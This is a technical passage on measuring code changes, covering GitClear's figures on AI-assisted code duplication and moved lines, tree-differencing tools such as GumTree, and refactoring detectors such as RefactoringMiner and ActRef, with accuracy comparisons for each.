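GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing programmers' work, has applied move and copy detection to more code than anyone else discussed here. Its figures are behind many of the claims that AI makes programmers add code rather than reorganise it. Harding and Kloster (2024), in *Coding on Copilot*, give the definitions it uses:

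| Operation | Definition |
|---|---|
| Added | a new, distinct line, excluding small changes to an existing line and lines that somebody added, removed and added again |
| Deleted | a line that somebody removed and did not add again for at least two weeks |
| Moved | a line cut and pasted into a new file, or a new function in the same file, with no change except to the whitespace before it |
| Updated | an existing line changed by "approximately three words or less" |
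| Find/replaced | a line in which a string changed, where the same string was replaced consistently in three or more places |
| Copy/pasted | an identical line committed to several files or functions in one commit, excluding programming-language keywords |
| No-op | a trivial change, such as different whitespace or a new line number within the same block of code |

Harding and Kloster leave no-ops out of their figures. Some of these could matter, because a line can change position within a function without being "moved" by this definition. For example, a bug fix might move a line from inside a loop to just after it. This changes only the line's indentation and number, so it could count as a no-op even though the program now behaves differently.

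A line that was both moved and edited does not count as "moved". If quote_total were moved to another file and its parameter renamed, four of its six lines would count as moved. The other two would count as updated if GitClear's software still linked them to the old file, and otherwise as deleted and added.

The three-word limit for updates is the same for long and short lines. Changing `total = 0` to `count = 1` leaves only the equals sign unchanged, but it counts as an update because just two words changed. Changing five words in a line of thirty would probably count as a deletion and an addition. Renaming a variable can be classed as updated if the variable occurs twice and as find/replaced if it occurs three times, though both edits are restructuring.

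The definition of copying is the least settled. In the 2024 report, copies had to be in the same commit. GitClear's documentation also allows adjacent commits, but requires the line to appear in at least three places. It excludes lines that occur hundreds of times in a project, such as copyright notices. GitClear's *Rich Diff Checker*, a free tool for comparing two files, looks for copies inside one file.

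When a programmer or model copies an existing function into one new file, the 2024 definition counts the function as added, not copied, because the commit contains only one copy. The repeated line in Edit 5 is "added" for the same reason. Yet people worry that AI does exactly this, repeating old code instead of reusing it. Harding and Kloster acknowledge the gap and suggest the true amount of copying might be double what they measured.

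### GitClear's figures

Harding and Kloster classified 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. According to the news site DevClass, about two thirds came from companies that had agreed to share anonymised data and the rest from open-source projects. The figures for 2025 come from GitClear slides published as LeadDev's *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025). All the figures are percentages of changed lines.

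| Year | Added | Deleted | Updated | Moved | Copy/pasted | Find/replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39.2 | 19.5 | 5.2 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 2021 | 39.5 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 24.8 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 41.0 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 20.5 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 5.5 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| 2025 | 44.3 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 | 4.3 |

Moved lines fell from a quarter of all changes to about a fifteenth, while copied lines doubled. The share of deleted lines rose slightly.

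Harding and Kloster projected moved lines at 13.4% for 2024 by asking an OpenAI model to extend the curve. The actual decline was steeper. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), based on 211 million changed lines, found more copied lines than moved ones for the first time. Summaries of that report differ on how much moved lines fell. *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (2025) reports a drop of 39.9%, while the blogger Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, reports a drop of 44%, to below 10% of changes.

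The newest figures, from GitClear and GitKraken, a company that makes Git software, cover 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose by 81% and reuse fell by 70%. Duplication here means five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat, and "reuse" is the measure of moved lines. A more direct measure of reuse, the number of calls to other functions in new commits, fell by 35%. Harding, who runs GitClear, found it encouraging that duplication had not risen as much as before.

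The duplication figures are hard to reconcile. LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reports that duplicated blocks of five or more lines became eight times as frequent during 2024. GitClear's page for the same report advertises "4x more code cloning". An 81% rise is far smaller than either, so the firm has presumably changed its method, sample or baseline. All three figures show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

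### Why moved lines might be falling

GitClear has a commercial interest in these results. Harding and Kloster's report recommends that managers track how much code their teams move and copy, and names GitClear as a tool for doing it. The firm also sells a productivity score that gives moved and copied lines no points. GitClear's *Diff Delta*, a set of slides about the score, puts moved code at 30% of all changed lines, higher than in any year in the table. This doesn't make the trend false, but it is a reason to want an independent measurement.

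The trend is also only a correlation, because the table compares years rather than code written with and without AI. Harding and Kloster assume that the prevalence of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, was zero in 2021, 5 to 10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. But the moved share fell by about 17% in both 2022 and 2023. If Copilot were the main cause, the second drop should have been larger. Bowley suggests layoffs at technology companies as another possible cause.

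The moved share would also fall if programmers moved as much code as before but wrote more of everything else, and some research finds large increases in output. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) estimates that Copilot increased added lines by 17.7% in the open-source projects studied. IT Brew reports that a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School found a 741% increase in lines of code with newer agents that edit code alongside a programmer.

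Extra added lines can't fully explain the drop in the share of moved lines, because they would have left the ratio of moved to deleted lines unchanged. In GitClear's figures, that ratio fell from 128 moved lines per 100 deleted in 2020 to 80 in 2023 and 32 in 2025. For the amount of moved code to have stayed the same, all other changes together would have had to grow to 1.64 times their 2020 level by 2023 and 4.5 times by 2025. Growth on that scale is possible given the figures for agents, but we can't tell from percentages alone whether it happened.

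Big reorganisations are another complication. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) matched deleted lines with added lines in a large collection of projects and found that 1.8 million lines had moved to another file. Two thirds of these moves were in 0.6% of the commits, each of which moved at least a hundred lines. If GitClear's data are similar, a small change in the number of bulk moves, or in which companies share their data, could noticeably alter the proportion of moved lines in a given year.

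AI tools may also move code in a way that GitClear's definition doesn't cover. A model that writes a function out again in its new location, instead of cutting and pasting it, can easily change a name or a comment. The edit would still be restructuring, but fewer of its lines would count as moved.

### Independent checks

Independent research supports the rise in duplication more than the fall in moved code. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) estimates that 8.7% of added lines were purely refactored or moved, and that another 1.4% mixed refactoring with other editing. This is well below GitClear's early figures, but the study excludes commits that changed more than 1,000 lines, which probably contain much of the moved code. It also gives only an overall level, so it can't confirm or refute the decline.

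*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed changes submitted for review) from AI agents and from people. It looks for Type-4 clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing but are written differently, and finds that the agents produced more redundant code. Line matching can't find these clones, so they would add to the duplication GitClear counts. Reviewers expressed less negative sentiment about the agents' pull requests than about people's, which suggests that they often didn't notice or mind the redundancy.

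An experiment in *Echoes of AI* (2025) found a difference in the same direction. Nine of the 39 programmers who used AI assistants introduced new duplication, compared with four of the 37 who worked without them. *Echoes of AI* describes such differences as minor, and with so few people, this one could be due to chance.

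## Comparing syntax trees

Tree differencing tools parse both versions of a file and match nodes of the two syntax trees instead of lines of text. They can often follow moved code even if the edit also renames a variable. But when an edit merges two duplicate pieces of code into one, most of these tools still can't match both originals to the merged code.

These tools produce an edit script. Each node in a tree has a label, which gives its type (such as "loop" or "number"), and some nodes also have a value (such as 1.2). The script can contain four operations:

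| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| insert | adds one node at a given place |
| delete | removes one node that has nothing below it |
| update | changes the value of a node |
| move | puts a node in a new place, with everything below it |

The tools first match old nodes with new ones, then work out the operations from the matches. Matching is the hard part. Finding the shortest script that includes moves is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly for all large trees, so the tools rely on rules of thumb.

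### How GumTree matches two trees

As Fluri, Würsch and colleagues note in *A Retrospective of ChangeDistiller* (2025), GumTree became the most widely used tool of this kind. Falleri, Morandat and colleagues introduced it in *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (2014). Edit 4, which removes the check for inactive items from quote_total, is a convenient example of how it works. In a simplified form of the tree that Python's own parser builds, the loop looks like this:

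```
OLD                                       NEW
for                                       for
    item                                      item
    .items                                    .items
        order                                     order
    if                                        total += item.price * item.qty
        .active
            item
        total += item.price * item.qty
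```

The line that adds to the total is itself a small tree of seven nodes, shown here on one line.

GumTree starts at the roots of both files' syntax trees and looks for identical subtrees, tallest first. When it finds a pair, it matches every node in them. Otherwise it goes down to the children and tries again. By default it skips single-node subtrees, because a name like `item` occurs in too many places. If a subtree has several possible matches, GumTree sets it aside and later picks the pair whose parents have the most in common.

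In Edit 4, this step matches all of `invoice_total`. In `quote_total`, it matches the parameter, `total = 0`, `order.items`, the line that adds to the total, and the return statement.

GumTree then works from the bottom up to match containers, which are nodes that have matched code below them but no partner of their own. It calculates how much two containers share:

```
similarity = 2 × matched pairs / (descendants of old node + descendants of new node)
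```

A container's descendants are all the nodes below it. A matched pair counts if it has one node below each container. The two containers must have the same label. GumTree chooses the candidate with the highest similarity, provided it is above a threshold (0.5 by default).

The old loop has 13 descendants and the new one has 10, with nine matched pairs between them. The loops' similarity is 18/23, or 0.78, so GumTree matches them. The old `if` is unmatched because the only `if` in the new file belongs to invoice_total and is already matched.

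After matching two containers, GumTree runs a recovery step that looks for further matches among the unmatched nodes inside them. Here it pairs the two loop variables called `item`. The original version uses an algorithm that finds the shortest edit script without moves. Its running time grows with the cube of the tree's size, so GumTree skips it for large containers.

In the last stage, GumTree derives the script using an algorithm published by Chawathe and colleagues in 1996. The algorithm deletes unmatched old nodes, inserts unmatched new ones, updates matched nodes whose value has changed, and moves matched nodes whose parent or order has changed. For Edit 4, the script moves the addition from the `if` to the loop, then deletes `item`, `.active` and `if`. The move has to come first because a node can be deleted only when nothing is left below it.

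While matching, the merge tool in *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2026) treats a move as a deletion and an insertion rather than as a basic operation, and it detects moves afterwards. If it misses a move, a restructuring edit will look like a removal and an addition, as it would in a line diff.

### From operations to a label

One simple rule is to label an edit additive if more than half of the operations in its script are inserts, subtractive if more than half are deletes, and restructuring if more than half are moves or updates. If no group has a majority, the edit is mixed.

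Edit 4 has three deletes and one move, so it is subtractive. In Edit 5, the old `if` becomes the `elif` branch of a new condition. Python's parser represents `elif` as an `if` nested inside another `if`, so GumTree can match the old check and the line below it to the new branch. The script has one move, which puts the old check under the new condition, and ten inserts. Three inserts are for `if order.include_all` and seven are for the second copy of the line that adds to the total. The edit is therefore additive, which is how a careful reader would classify it.

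In both cases the tree script describes the edit more precisely than the line counts do. For Edit 5, the line diff shows a deleted line although no code disappeared, while the tree script contains no deletes.

Formatting changes mostly disappear as well. If a formatter splits one long line into three, the tree stays the same. In an early study with the tree tool ChangeDistiller, Fluri and colleagues found many cases where only small textual changes, such as indentation, caused large numbers of added and deleted lines. But indentation that changes what a Python program does still shows up. If somebody indented the last line of find_coupon into the loop, the tree script would contain a move, while Git's -w option would hide the change.

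A changed expression can also be a single update. Changing the tax factor from 1.2 to 1.25 updates one number, so under the majority rule the edit is wrongly classified as restructuring. Renaming a variable also produces updates, but it is correctly classified as restructuring. A classifier therefore has to check what each update changed, for example whether it consistently replaced one name with another.

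Counting operations also treats moves and deletes unequally, since a move counts once however much code it carries, while deletes count node by node. In the simplified tree, quote_total has 25 nodes. An edit that moved ten such functions and deleted one would have ten moves and 25 deletes, so the rule would classify it as subtractive. Counting the nodes inside each moved subtree would fix this, but Edit 4 would then have seven moved nodes and three deleted ones, and the rule would classify it as restructuring. Looking at the inserts and deletes separately, as with the residual after line matching, is probably better.

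The counts also depend on the parser and the settings. If a parser gives `elif` its own label, for instance, GumTree can't match it with the old `if` in Edit 5. *Hyperparameter Optimization for AST Differencing* (Martinez, Falleri and Monperrus, 2020) lists four ways GumTree can represent Java code as a tree. It also reports that changing the thresholds gave a shorter script than the default in up to 53% of cases, in tests on 100,000 pairs of Java files. Counts from two studies that both used GumTree may therefore not be comparable.

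### ChangeDistiller, MTDiff, IJM and the newer GumTree

ChangeDistiller (2007) predates GumTree and uses a coarser tree whose smallest nodes are whole statements. It matches statements first, then the loops, conditions and other nodes that contain them. Mangold explains in *Accelerating AST Based Code Differencing* that ChangeDistiller compares the text of two statements by their bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring characters. The score is twice the number of shared bigrams divided by the total number in both statements.

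This method has trouble with short statements. For example, `total = 0` and `count = 0` have eight bigrams each and share three, so their similarity is 6/16, or 0.375. Falleri and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they tested ChangeDistiller. At that threshold the two statements don't match, so renaming the variable would look like deleting one statement and inserting another.

ChangeDistiller also groups its operations into 40 change types, such as a changed return type, and gives each a level of significance. These types are easier to interpret than raw operations. In a test on 1,064 changes classified by hand, ChangeDistiller's estimates of the number of changes had an average error of 34%, compared with 79% for the algorithm it adapted.

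MTDiff (2016) builds on ChangeDistiller. It first removes unchanged subtrees, which leaves less code to match, and then runs ChangeDistiller's algorithm. Four further steps look for matches that the algorithm missed, mainly to shorten the edit script by replacing deletes and inserts with moves.

IJM, short for Iterative Java Matcher, is a 2018 variant of GumTree for Java. It divides each file into its declarations, such as methods and fields, and first matches those with the same signature. It also uses names when matching nodes, and merges many name nodes into their parents so that a variable can't match a method merely because both have names. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis discovered that this merging can make IJM miss simple calls that moved unchanged, because a call to a method without arguments shrinks to a single node, and GumTree's first step skips single nodes.

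In *Fine-grained, accurate and scalable source code differencing* (2024), Falleri and Martinez describe a newer version of GumTree that replaces the slow recovery step with three quick checks on the leftover nodes inside two matched containers. GumTree first pairs identical subtrees, then subtrees with the same shape but different values. Finally, if each container has only one leftover node of a given type, GumTree pairs those two nodes and repeats the process inside them.

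Falleri and Martinez report that matching became 50 to 300% faster and that the median script was about half as long. When seven participants compared scripts from the two versions, they judged the new script better in about 90% of the cases where it was shorter. This suggests that much of the extra length in the old scripts was noise, though it doesn't show that the shortest script is always right.

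### When a shorter script is wrong

GumTree's developers measured quality by script length, reasoning that a shorter script is easier to understand. Martinez and colleagues also optimised for short scripts. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis give a counterexample from Buck, Facebook's build tool. A developer moved almost the whole body of the method getAllPaths into a new method, getAllPathsWork, which takes a different type of input. The original method stayed and called the new one, with some added code to store results for reuse.

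GumTree matches the old getAllPaths to getAllPathsWork because they share the most code. The statements inside then appear to have stayed in place, so the edit script needs many fewer moves. But the shorter script shows getAllPaths renamed to getAllPathsWork and a new method called getAllPaths, which would mislead a reviewer. A classifier would also miss most of the moved code and count the surviving getAllPaths as an addition.

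The same error can occur with Edit 1, which moves the loop shared by invoice_total and quote_total into a new function, subtotal. Suppose GumTree matches the new loop with the old one from invoice_total. The old invoice_total has 26 descendants and subtotal has 21, and there are then 19 matched pairs between them, including the parameter and `total = 0`. Their similarity is 2 × 19 / (26 + 21), or 0.81, so GumTree matches the two functions. The new invoice_total shares little with the old one except its name and parameter.

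If each whole statement or function header counts as one node, a script based on this match has nine operations, and a script that keeps the two versions of `invoice_total` together has ten. The second match is correct, but it needs more operations because the loop and `total = 0` have to move to a new function, which counts as two moves.

### Merged duplicates

Even the ten-operation script for Edit 1 contains four deletes, which remove the copy of the loop in quote_total and the line before it. GumTree, ChangeDistiller, MTDiff and IJM give each node at most one partner, so one of the two old copies must go unmatched. Matching both copies requires a many-to-one mapping, in which several old nodes share one new counterpart.

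When an edit merges duplicate code, the leftover copy doesn't always appear as deleted. In a commit to Alluxio, a data storage system, a developer merged two copies of a loop in the method allocateBlock into a new method, getCandidateDirInTier. GumTree matched one copy correctly but matched the other with unrelated new code in allocateBlock, which made the merge very hard to recognise.

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis solve this by extending RefactoringMiner, a tool for detecting refactorings, to compare trees. The tool uses the calls to the new method to find the old code that matches its body. Because allocateBlock calls getCandidateDirInTier in two places, RefactoringMiner matches the new method's body twice, each time only against old code from the part of allocateBlock where the call now is, which keeps the two copies separate. The same approach suits Edit 1, where each of the old functions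 now calls subtotal once.

The reverse case, a one-to-many mapping, occurs when somebody copies code. Higo and colleagues added a "copy-and-paste" operation to tree scripts to handle this, but it doesn't cover merging. With that operation, the second copy of the line in Edit 5 could count as one copy instead of seven inserts. Whether the edit is still additive then depends on whether a copy counts as new code, which can't be determined from the tree.

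### Moves between files

Most tree tools compare one pair of files at a time, so they can't detect that a method moved from one file to another. They can also produce false matches. In one commit to Crate, a database, the methods downstreamNodes and downstreamExecutionNodeId moved from the class NestedLoopNode to its parent class, while leftMergeNode and rightMergeNode moved into NestedLoopNode from a different class. GumTree matched the two methods that left the file with the two that arrived. A reviewer would conclude that somebody had renamed and rewritten them.

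The same could happen with a variant of Edit 3. If find_coupon had replaced quote_total in orders.py instead of going into its own file, each version would have one leftover function. The third check in the newer GumTree would probably pair these two functions, then their loops and conditions. GumTree would then report a deletion and an unrelated addition mostly as updates, and the majority rule could classify the edit as restructuring.

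An extension called Staged Tree Matching searches for moves between files. It first compares each pair of files as usual. It then joins the trees of all the old files under one artificial root, does the same for the new files, and matches the nodes that are still unmatched. For Edit 2, the first stage matches invoice_total and leaves quote_total unmatched. The second stage finds quote_total in quotes.py, so the edit becomes a single move. But the extension can't correct the false matches in the Crate commit if the first stage has already made them.

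The table below applies the majority rule to all five edits. It counts each statement, condition, loop and function header as one node and leaves out the nodes for whole files.

| Edit and method | Insert | Delete | Update | Move | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one-to-one, shorter script | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | mixed |
| 1, one-to-one, functions matched by name | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | mixed |
| 1, many-to-one | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | restructuring |
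| 2, file by file | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | mixed |
| 2, all files together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | restructuring |
| 3, either way | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | mixed |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | mixed |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | additive |

The table counts each merged piece of code in the many-to-one version of Edit 1 as one move. Edits 2 and 3 have identical counts when the trees are compared file by file, as they do in a line diff. Edit 4 is subtractive in the detailed tree but mixed here, because deleting the check takes one operation instead of three.

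### How often the tools make mistakes

The first test of GumTree was encouraging but easy. Three of its developers independently judged its output for 144 file changes. Most or all of these were small, since ChangeDistiller had found only one change in each. For 137 of them, at least two developers thought the output explained the change well. At least two found it clearer than a line diff in 66 cases and less clear in 12.

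Fan, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Differential Testing Approach for Evaluating Abstract Syntax Tree Mapping Algorithms*, looked for mistakes on a much larger scale, running GumTree, MTDiff and IJM on 263,165 file revisions from ten Java projects. If two tools match the same statement or word differently, at least one of them is usually wrong. Fan and colleagues wrote a program to identify which, using criteria such as how many words the matched statements share and whether their parents also match.

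The program found inaccurate matches in 20 to 29% of file revisions for GumTree, 25 to 36% for MTDiff and 21 to 30% for IJM, depending on the project. Twelve experts checked the program's results by judging the tools' matches for 200 statements. They confirmed 98 to 100% of the mistakes the program reported, but it missed 25 to 35% of the mistakes they found, so the true error rates are probably higher.

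However, many of these mistakes wouldn't change an edit's label. A file revision counts as inaccurate if the tool mismatches a single word, even if the rest of the script is correct. The program can also misjudge refactorings. Its only two false alarms among the 200 statements came when GumTree and IJM had correctly followed an expression that a developer had moved into a new variable.

Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of correct matches instead of comparing tools with each other. It covers 800 bug-fixing and 188 refactoring commits, all in Java. For each commit, they inspected the output of six tools or tool versions, combined the correct parts and added matches that every tool had missed, which took six person-months. About 3% of the commits contained debatable matches, which they settled by discussion or, occasionally, by a vote in their research group.

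The table gives precision, the percentage of a tool's matches that are correct, followed by recall, the percentage of the correct matches that the tool finds. Both exclude code in unchanged declarations. GumTree "greedy" uses the original recovery step, and "simple" uses the newer one.

| Tool | All commits | Refactoring commits | Merged or copied code | Moves between files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
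| RefactoringMiner 3.0 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 99.7 / 99.5 | 99.7 / 98.4 | 100 / 99.6 |
| GumTree 3.0 greedy | 97.3 / 91.2 | 91.5 / 74.1 | 47.0 / 10.4 | 90.9 / 96.8 |
| GumTree 3.0 simple | 97.2 / 91.3 | 91.7 / 73.9 | 59.3 / 10.3 | 90.3 / 97.3 |
| GumTree 2.1.0 | 96.7 / 90.4 | 90.2 / 70.9 | 44.3 / 8.7 | – |
| MTDiff | 97.1 / 91.6 | 93.3 / 75.7 | 29.6 / 7.5 | – |
| IJM | 97.5 / 90.6 | 92.8 / 71.5 | 18.3 / 2.6 | – |

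GumTree can't normally find moves between files, so Alikhanifard and Tsantalis added Staged Tree Matching to it to get the results in the last column. That column also includes matches between parts of statements, while the others cover only whole statements and declarations.

Every tool had precision and recall above 98% on bug-fix commits, most of which change a few lines in one method. On refactoring commits, recall fell to between 71 and 76% for every tool except RefactoringMiner. This is a serious problem for classification because a missed match usually becomes a delete and an insert, so the tools understate restructuring most in the commits that contain a lot of it.

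Both versions of GumTree 3.0 were particularly weak on renamed variables, finding only about 41% of the correct matches for the affected statements. A rename is in theory a series of updates, but many of these statements will look deleted and rewritten.

RefactoringMiner's scores call for some caution. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis developed the tool and also decided which matches were correct. One of their criteria was whether a diff looked natural and easy to understand, so they could have favoured their own tool's style. The benchmark's refactoring commits come from a dataset connected with an earlier version of RefactoringMiner. They include only commits that modified one or two files, and larger reorganisations could be harder.

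The other tools' low recall on merged code is easier to believe, since they don't support many-to-one mappings. But that restriction may not explain the whole shortfall. When two copies merge into one, a one-to-one tool can still match one of them and find half the pairs. A recall of about 10% suggests that the tools often miss both copies, unless many of the merges combine far more than two.

*Analyzing Iterative Improvements to Structural Code Diffs* compares the speed and script quality of GumTree's two recovery methods with those of HyperDiff, which uses compressed trees. *Hybrid Structured Editing* (2026) uses tree differencing inside a code editor to update the tree after changes to the text. When a number moves, the script detaches its node and attaches it elsewhere, so the editor can still recognise it as the same number. Comparing versions this often should make matching easier,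 because less has changed between them, but a project's commit history doesn't contain these intermediate versions.

Lu and colleagues chose to improve text diffs instead, partly because tree tools need a parser for every language and need updating as languages change. A commit that modifies Python code, a web page and a configuration file may need three parsers. RefactoringMiner depends even more on the language, since it also has to account for how methods, calls and classes work. It was originally a Java tool. Fluri and colleagues mention support for Python but recommend extending the tool to more languages.

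## Detecting named refactorings

A refactoring detector compares two versions of a program and reports the refactorings it recognises, using names from catalogues like Fowler's. Extract Method moves part of a method (a function that belongs to a class) into a new method. Inline Method does the reverse, replacing calls to a method with the method's body. Each report lists which old code corresponds to which new code, so a detector can find matches that line diffs and most tree tools miss.

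Refactoring detectors are hard to evaluate. For example, *RefModel* (2025) reports that Ref-Finder, an early detector, had a published precision of 79% and recall of 95%. But *Why We Refactor?* (2016) cites an independent test that found a precision of 35% and recall of 24%.

In *The story of RefactoringMiner. Slow research, long-term impact*, Tsantalis (2026) describes a flaw in how Ref-Finder was evaluated that may explain part of the gap. Ref-Finder's developers made their list of correct refactorings by running the tool with a loose similarity threshold and checking the output by hand. They then measured recall by running it again with a stricter threshold. If Ref-Finder missed a refactoring both times, its measured recall didn't drop.

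### How RefactoringMiner matches two versions

RefactoringMiner, from Tsantalis's group, takes as input the versions of all changed files from before and after an edit. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis describe its four phases. A signature here is a class's full name, or a method's name and parameter types.

1. RefactoringMiner pairs classes that have identical signatures, then the methods and fields inside them.
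2. Within each pair of classes, it compares every leftover old method with every leftover new one and keeps the best matches. This finds renamed methods, changed parameters, and methods that merged or split.
3. It pairs leftover classes by the methods and fields they share, which finds renamed and moved classes. It then repeats the first two phases inside each new pair.
4. It compares the methods still left over anywhere in the edit, which finds methods that moved from one class to another.

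RefactoringMiner detects Extract Method by comparing method bodies. After pairing an old method with its new version, it matches their statements. If some old statements have no match, it compares them with the methods the edit added to the same class. It reports an extraction if the matched statements outnumber the unmatched ones. For Inline Method, it compares unmatched new statements with the methods the edit removed.

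RefactoringMiner matches two statements by replacing parts of one with parts of the other, such as one variable name with another, or a variable with a call. It tries every replacement that the language's grammar allows and accepts the pair only if the statements become identical, whereas many tools accept any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. It also checks that the replacements are consistent across the class. The replacements are also evidence of refactorings, because a variable that changes to the same new name everywhere was probably renamed.

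Tsantalis gives an example in which a programmer moves the creation of a network address out of a loop and into a new method, createAddress. These are the old and new statements:

```java
addresses[i] = new Address("127.0.0.1", PORTS.incrementAndGet());
return new Address(host, port);
```

The text of the assignment and the `return` statement is only about 30% similar, so a threshold of 50% would reject the match. RefactoringMiner first strips away the assignment and the `return`, leaving two `new Address(...)` expressions. It then replaces the parameters `host` and `port` with the arguments that the loop now passes to `createAddress`, `"127.0.0.1"` and `ports.incrementAndGet()`. The only remaining difference is `ports`, which the same edit introduced in place of `PORTS`, and the expressions are identical after that replacement.

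RefactoringMiner's matching method does not need a threshold tuned for each project, but it still needs rules of thumb when a statement has several possible matches. In 76% of the 988 commits in Alikhanifard and Tsantalis's benchmark, at least one statement, such as a "return" or "break", occurred more than once in identical form. RefactoringMiner ranks the possible matches by criteria such as text, nesting depth and surrounding statements.

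### Edits 1 and 2 in RefactoringMiner

Suppose orders.py were a Java class called Orders, with invoice_total and quote_total as its methods. Edit 1 merges the loop they share into a new method, subtotal. In phase 1, RefactoringMiner pairs the old and new versions of Orders. It then pairs the old and new versions of invoice_total and quote_total, because their signatures haven't changed, which leaves only subtotal unpaired.

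Next, RefactoringMiner compares the old and new bodies of `invoice_total`. The two return statements become identical if it replaces the variable `total` with the call `subtotal(order)`. The other four old statements (`total = 0`, the loop, the check and the addition) have no match in the new body. It compares them with the body of `subtotal` and finds an exact match for all four. At most one statement in `subtotal`, `return total`, remains unmatched, so it reports Extract Method.

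Applying the same steps to quote_total produces a second Extract Method report, with the same four statements in subtotal as the destination. Together, the two reports form a many-to-one mapping, which most tree tools can't produce.

Edit 2 moves quote_total to a new file, which in Java would contain a new class, Quotes. Phase 1 pairs the old and new versions of Orders and of invoice_total. Phase 2 has no new method in Orders to compare with quote_total, and phase 3 has no old class to compare with Quotes. In phase 4, quote_total is the only unmatched method on each side, and all five of its statements match. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis classify a method's move to a new file as Extract Class or Extract Superclass, and a move between existing files as a method move, so the name depends on whether Quotes already existed.

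Edits 3, 4 and 5 should produce no reports, so the detector would separate the two restructuring edits from the rest. But it can't distinguish Edit 4, which is subtractive, from Edit 5, which is additive.

### How accurate it is

To measure a detection tool's accuracy, researchers need a list of the refactorings that really occurred. Tsantalis's group first ran RefactoringMiner and a rival tool, RefDiff, on 538 commits from 185 open-source projects. Three people spent three months checking all 4,108 reported refactorings by hand. For a later version, the group ran six tools or tool versions and checked another 5,830 reports, of which 4,038 were correct. The combined list contains 7,226 refactorings of 40 types.

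The list has since grown to about 19,000 refactorings, and RefactoringMiner now supports more than 100 types. Tsantalis reports a precision of 99% and a recall of 97% for detecting refactorings. The tool's accuracy at matching tree nodes is a separate measure.

The precision is more convincing than the recall. People checked the reports individually, but the original list contains only refactorings that at least one tool found, so the recall ignores any that every tool missed. Two or more tools found 72% of the 7,226 refactorings. Only one tool found each of the other 28%, which suggests that another tool would have found more.

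*An Empirical Study on the Impact of Change Granularity in Refactoring Detection* includes a small check of RefactoringMiner's precision under harder conditions. The researchers combined consecutive commits in the mbassador project so that each comparison covered more changes. One of them reviewed 55 refactorings that RefactoringMiner had detected and found two errors, for a precision of 96%. In one error, RefactoringMiner mistook the test testCompleteRemoval for a renamed version of testRemove1.

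People can also disagree about what counts as a particular refactoring. *RefModel* mentions a comparison between detectors and Eclipse, a programming environment that can refactor code automatically. In four of six scenarios, most participants preferred the way Eclipse handled the refactoring.

### Python and other languages

The original list of 7,226 refactorings comes from Java, and Java has the best detectors. Tsantalis lists support for several languages as a current feature of RefactoringMiner, but high accuracy in Java doesn't guarantee high accuracy in other languages.

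RefDiff works on Java, JavaScript and C. It uses a simplified tree without language-specific syntax, and compares code with TF-IDF, a text-search technique that gives rare words more weight. Silva (2020), who developed it, reports a precision of 96% and a recall of 80%. *Detecting Refactoring Commits in Machine Learning Python Projects* (2024) gives 88 to 91% for both measures, which presumably refers to JavaScript and C. RefDiff covers only about ten types of refactoring. Another tool, RefDetect, has a precision of 96% and a recall of 94% for C++, according to the same paper.

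Refactorings are harder to detect in Python, partly because programmers usually don't declare the types of variables and parameters, so a detector has less information for matching them. In *ActRef*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) add that Python programmers often change small parts of a complicated statement, which causes trouble for tools that match whole statements. They tried a version of RefactoringMiner that translates Python's syntax trees into Java's, but it detected no refactorings, even in its developers' own data.

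Their tool, ActRef, starts with the inserts, deletes, moves and updates that GumTree finds. It corrects some of GumTree's matches, then applies rules for 15 types of refactoring. Wang and colleagues compared it with two language models and PyRef, an earlier Python detector, on 500 commits containing 1,914 refactorings. The table gives precision followed by recall, in percent. The last column covers five types for PyRef and all tested types for the others.

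| Tool | Extract Method | Inline Method | Rename Method | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActRef | 56 / 84 | 34 / 79 | 90 / 98 | 80 / 92 |
| PyRef | 94 / 35 | 67 / 24 | 95 / 68 | 76 / 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 / 77 | 28 / 57 | 96 / 71 | 58 / 63 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 46 / 72 | 8 / 5 | 91 / 56 | 57 / 43 |

The choice of tool would matter a lot for edits like Edit 1. PyRef misses about two thirds of extractions. ActRef finds most of them, but nearly half of its reports are wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these errors to GumTree. If GumTree matches the old function with the extracted one, as it did with getAllPaths in Buck, ActRef reports a renamed function instead of an extraction.

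The test probably favours ActRef somewhat. If ActRef and PyRef both reported a refactoring, Wang and colleagues counted it as real without checking. The commits also came from earlier datasets, which included only commits where older tools had found something, so complicated cases are probably underrepresented. The two language models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

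### What the name says about the shape

Extract Method can make a program longer or shorter. Suppose a block of k lines occurs d times, and an edit replaces all the copies with calls to one new function. The function needs h extra lines, such as a header, a return and a blank line. If the calls fit into lines that already exist:

```
net line delta = h − (d − 1) × k
```

For Edit 1, h is 3, d is 2 and k is 4, so the net delta is −1. If the file had contained only invoice_total, d would have been 1 and the same extraction would have added three lines. Extracting code that occurs only once therefore usually adds lines, and inlining a function with only one caller usually removes them. Inlining a long function into several callers makes the program longer, because each caller gets its own copy.

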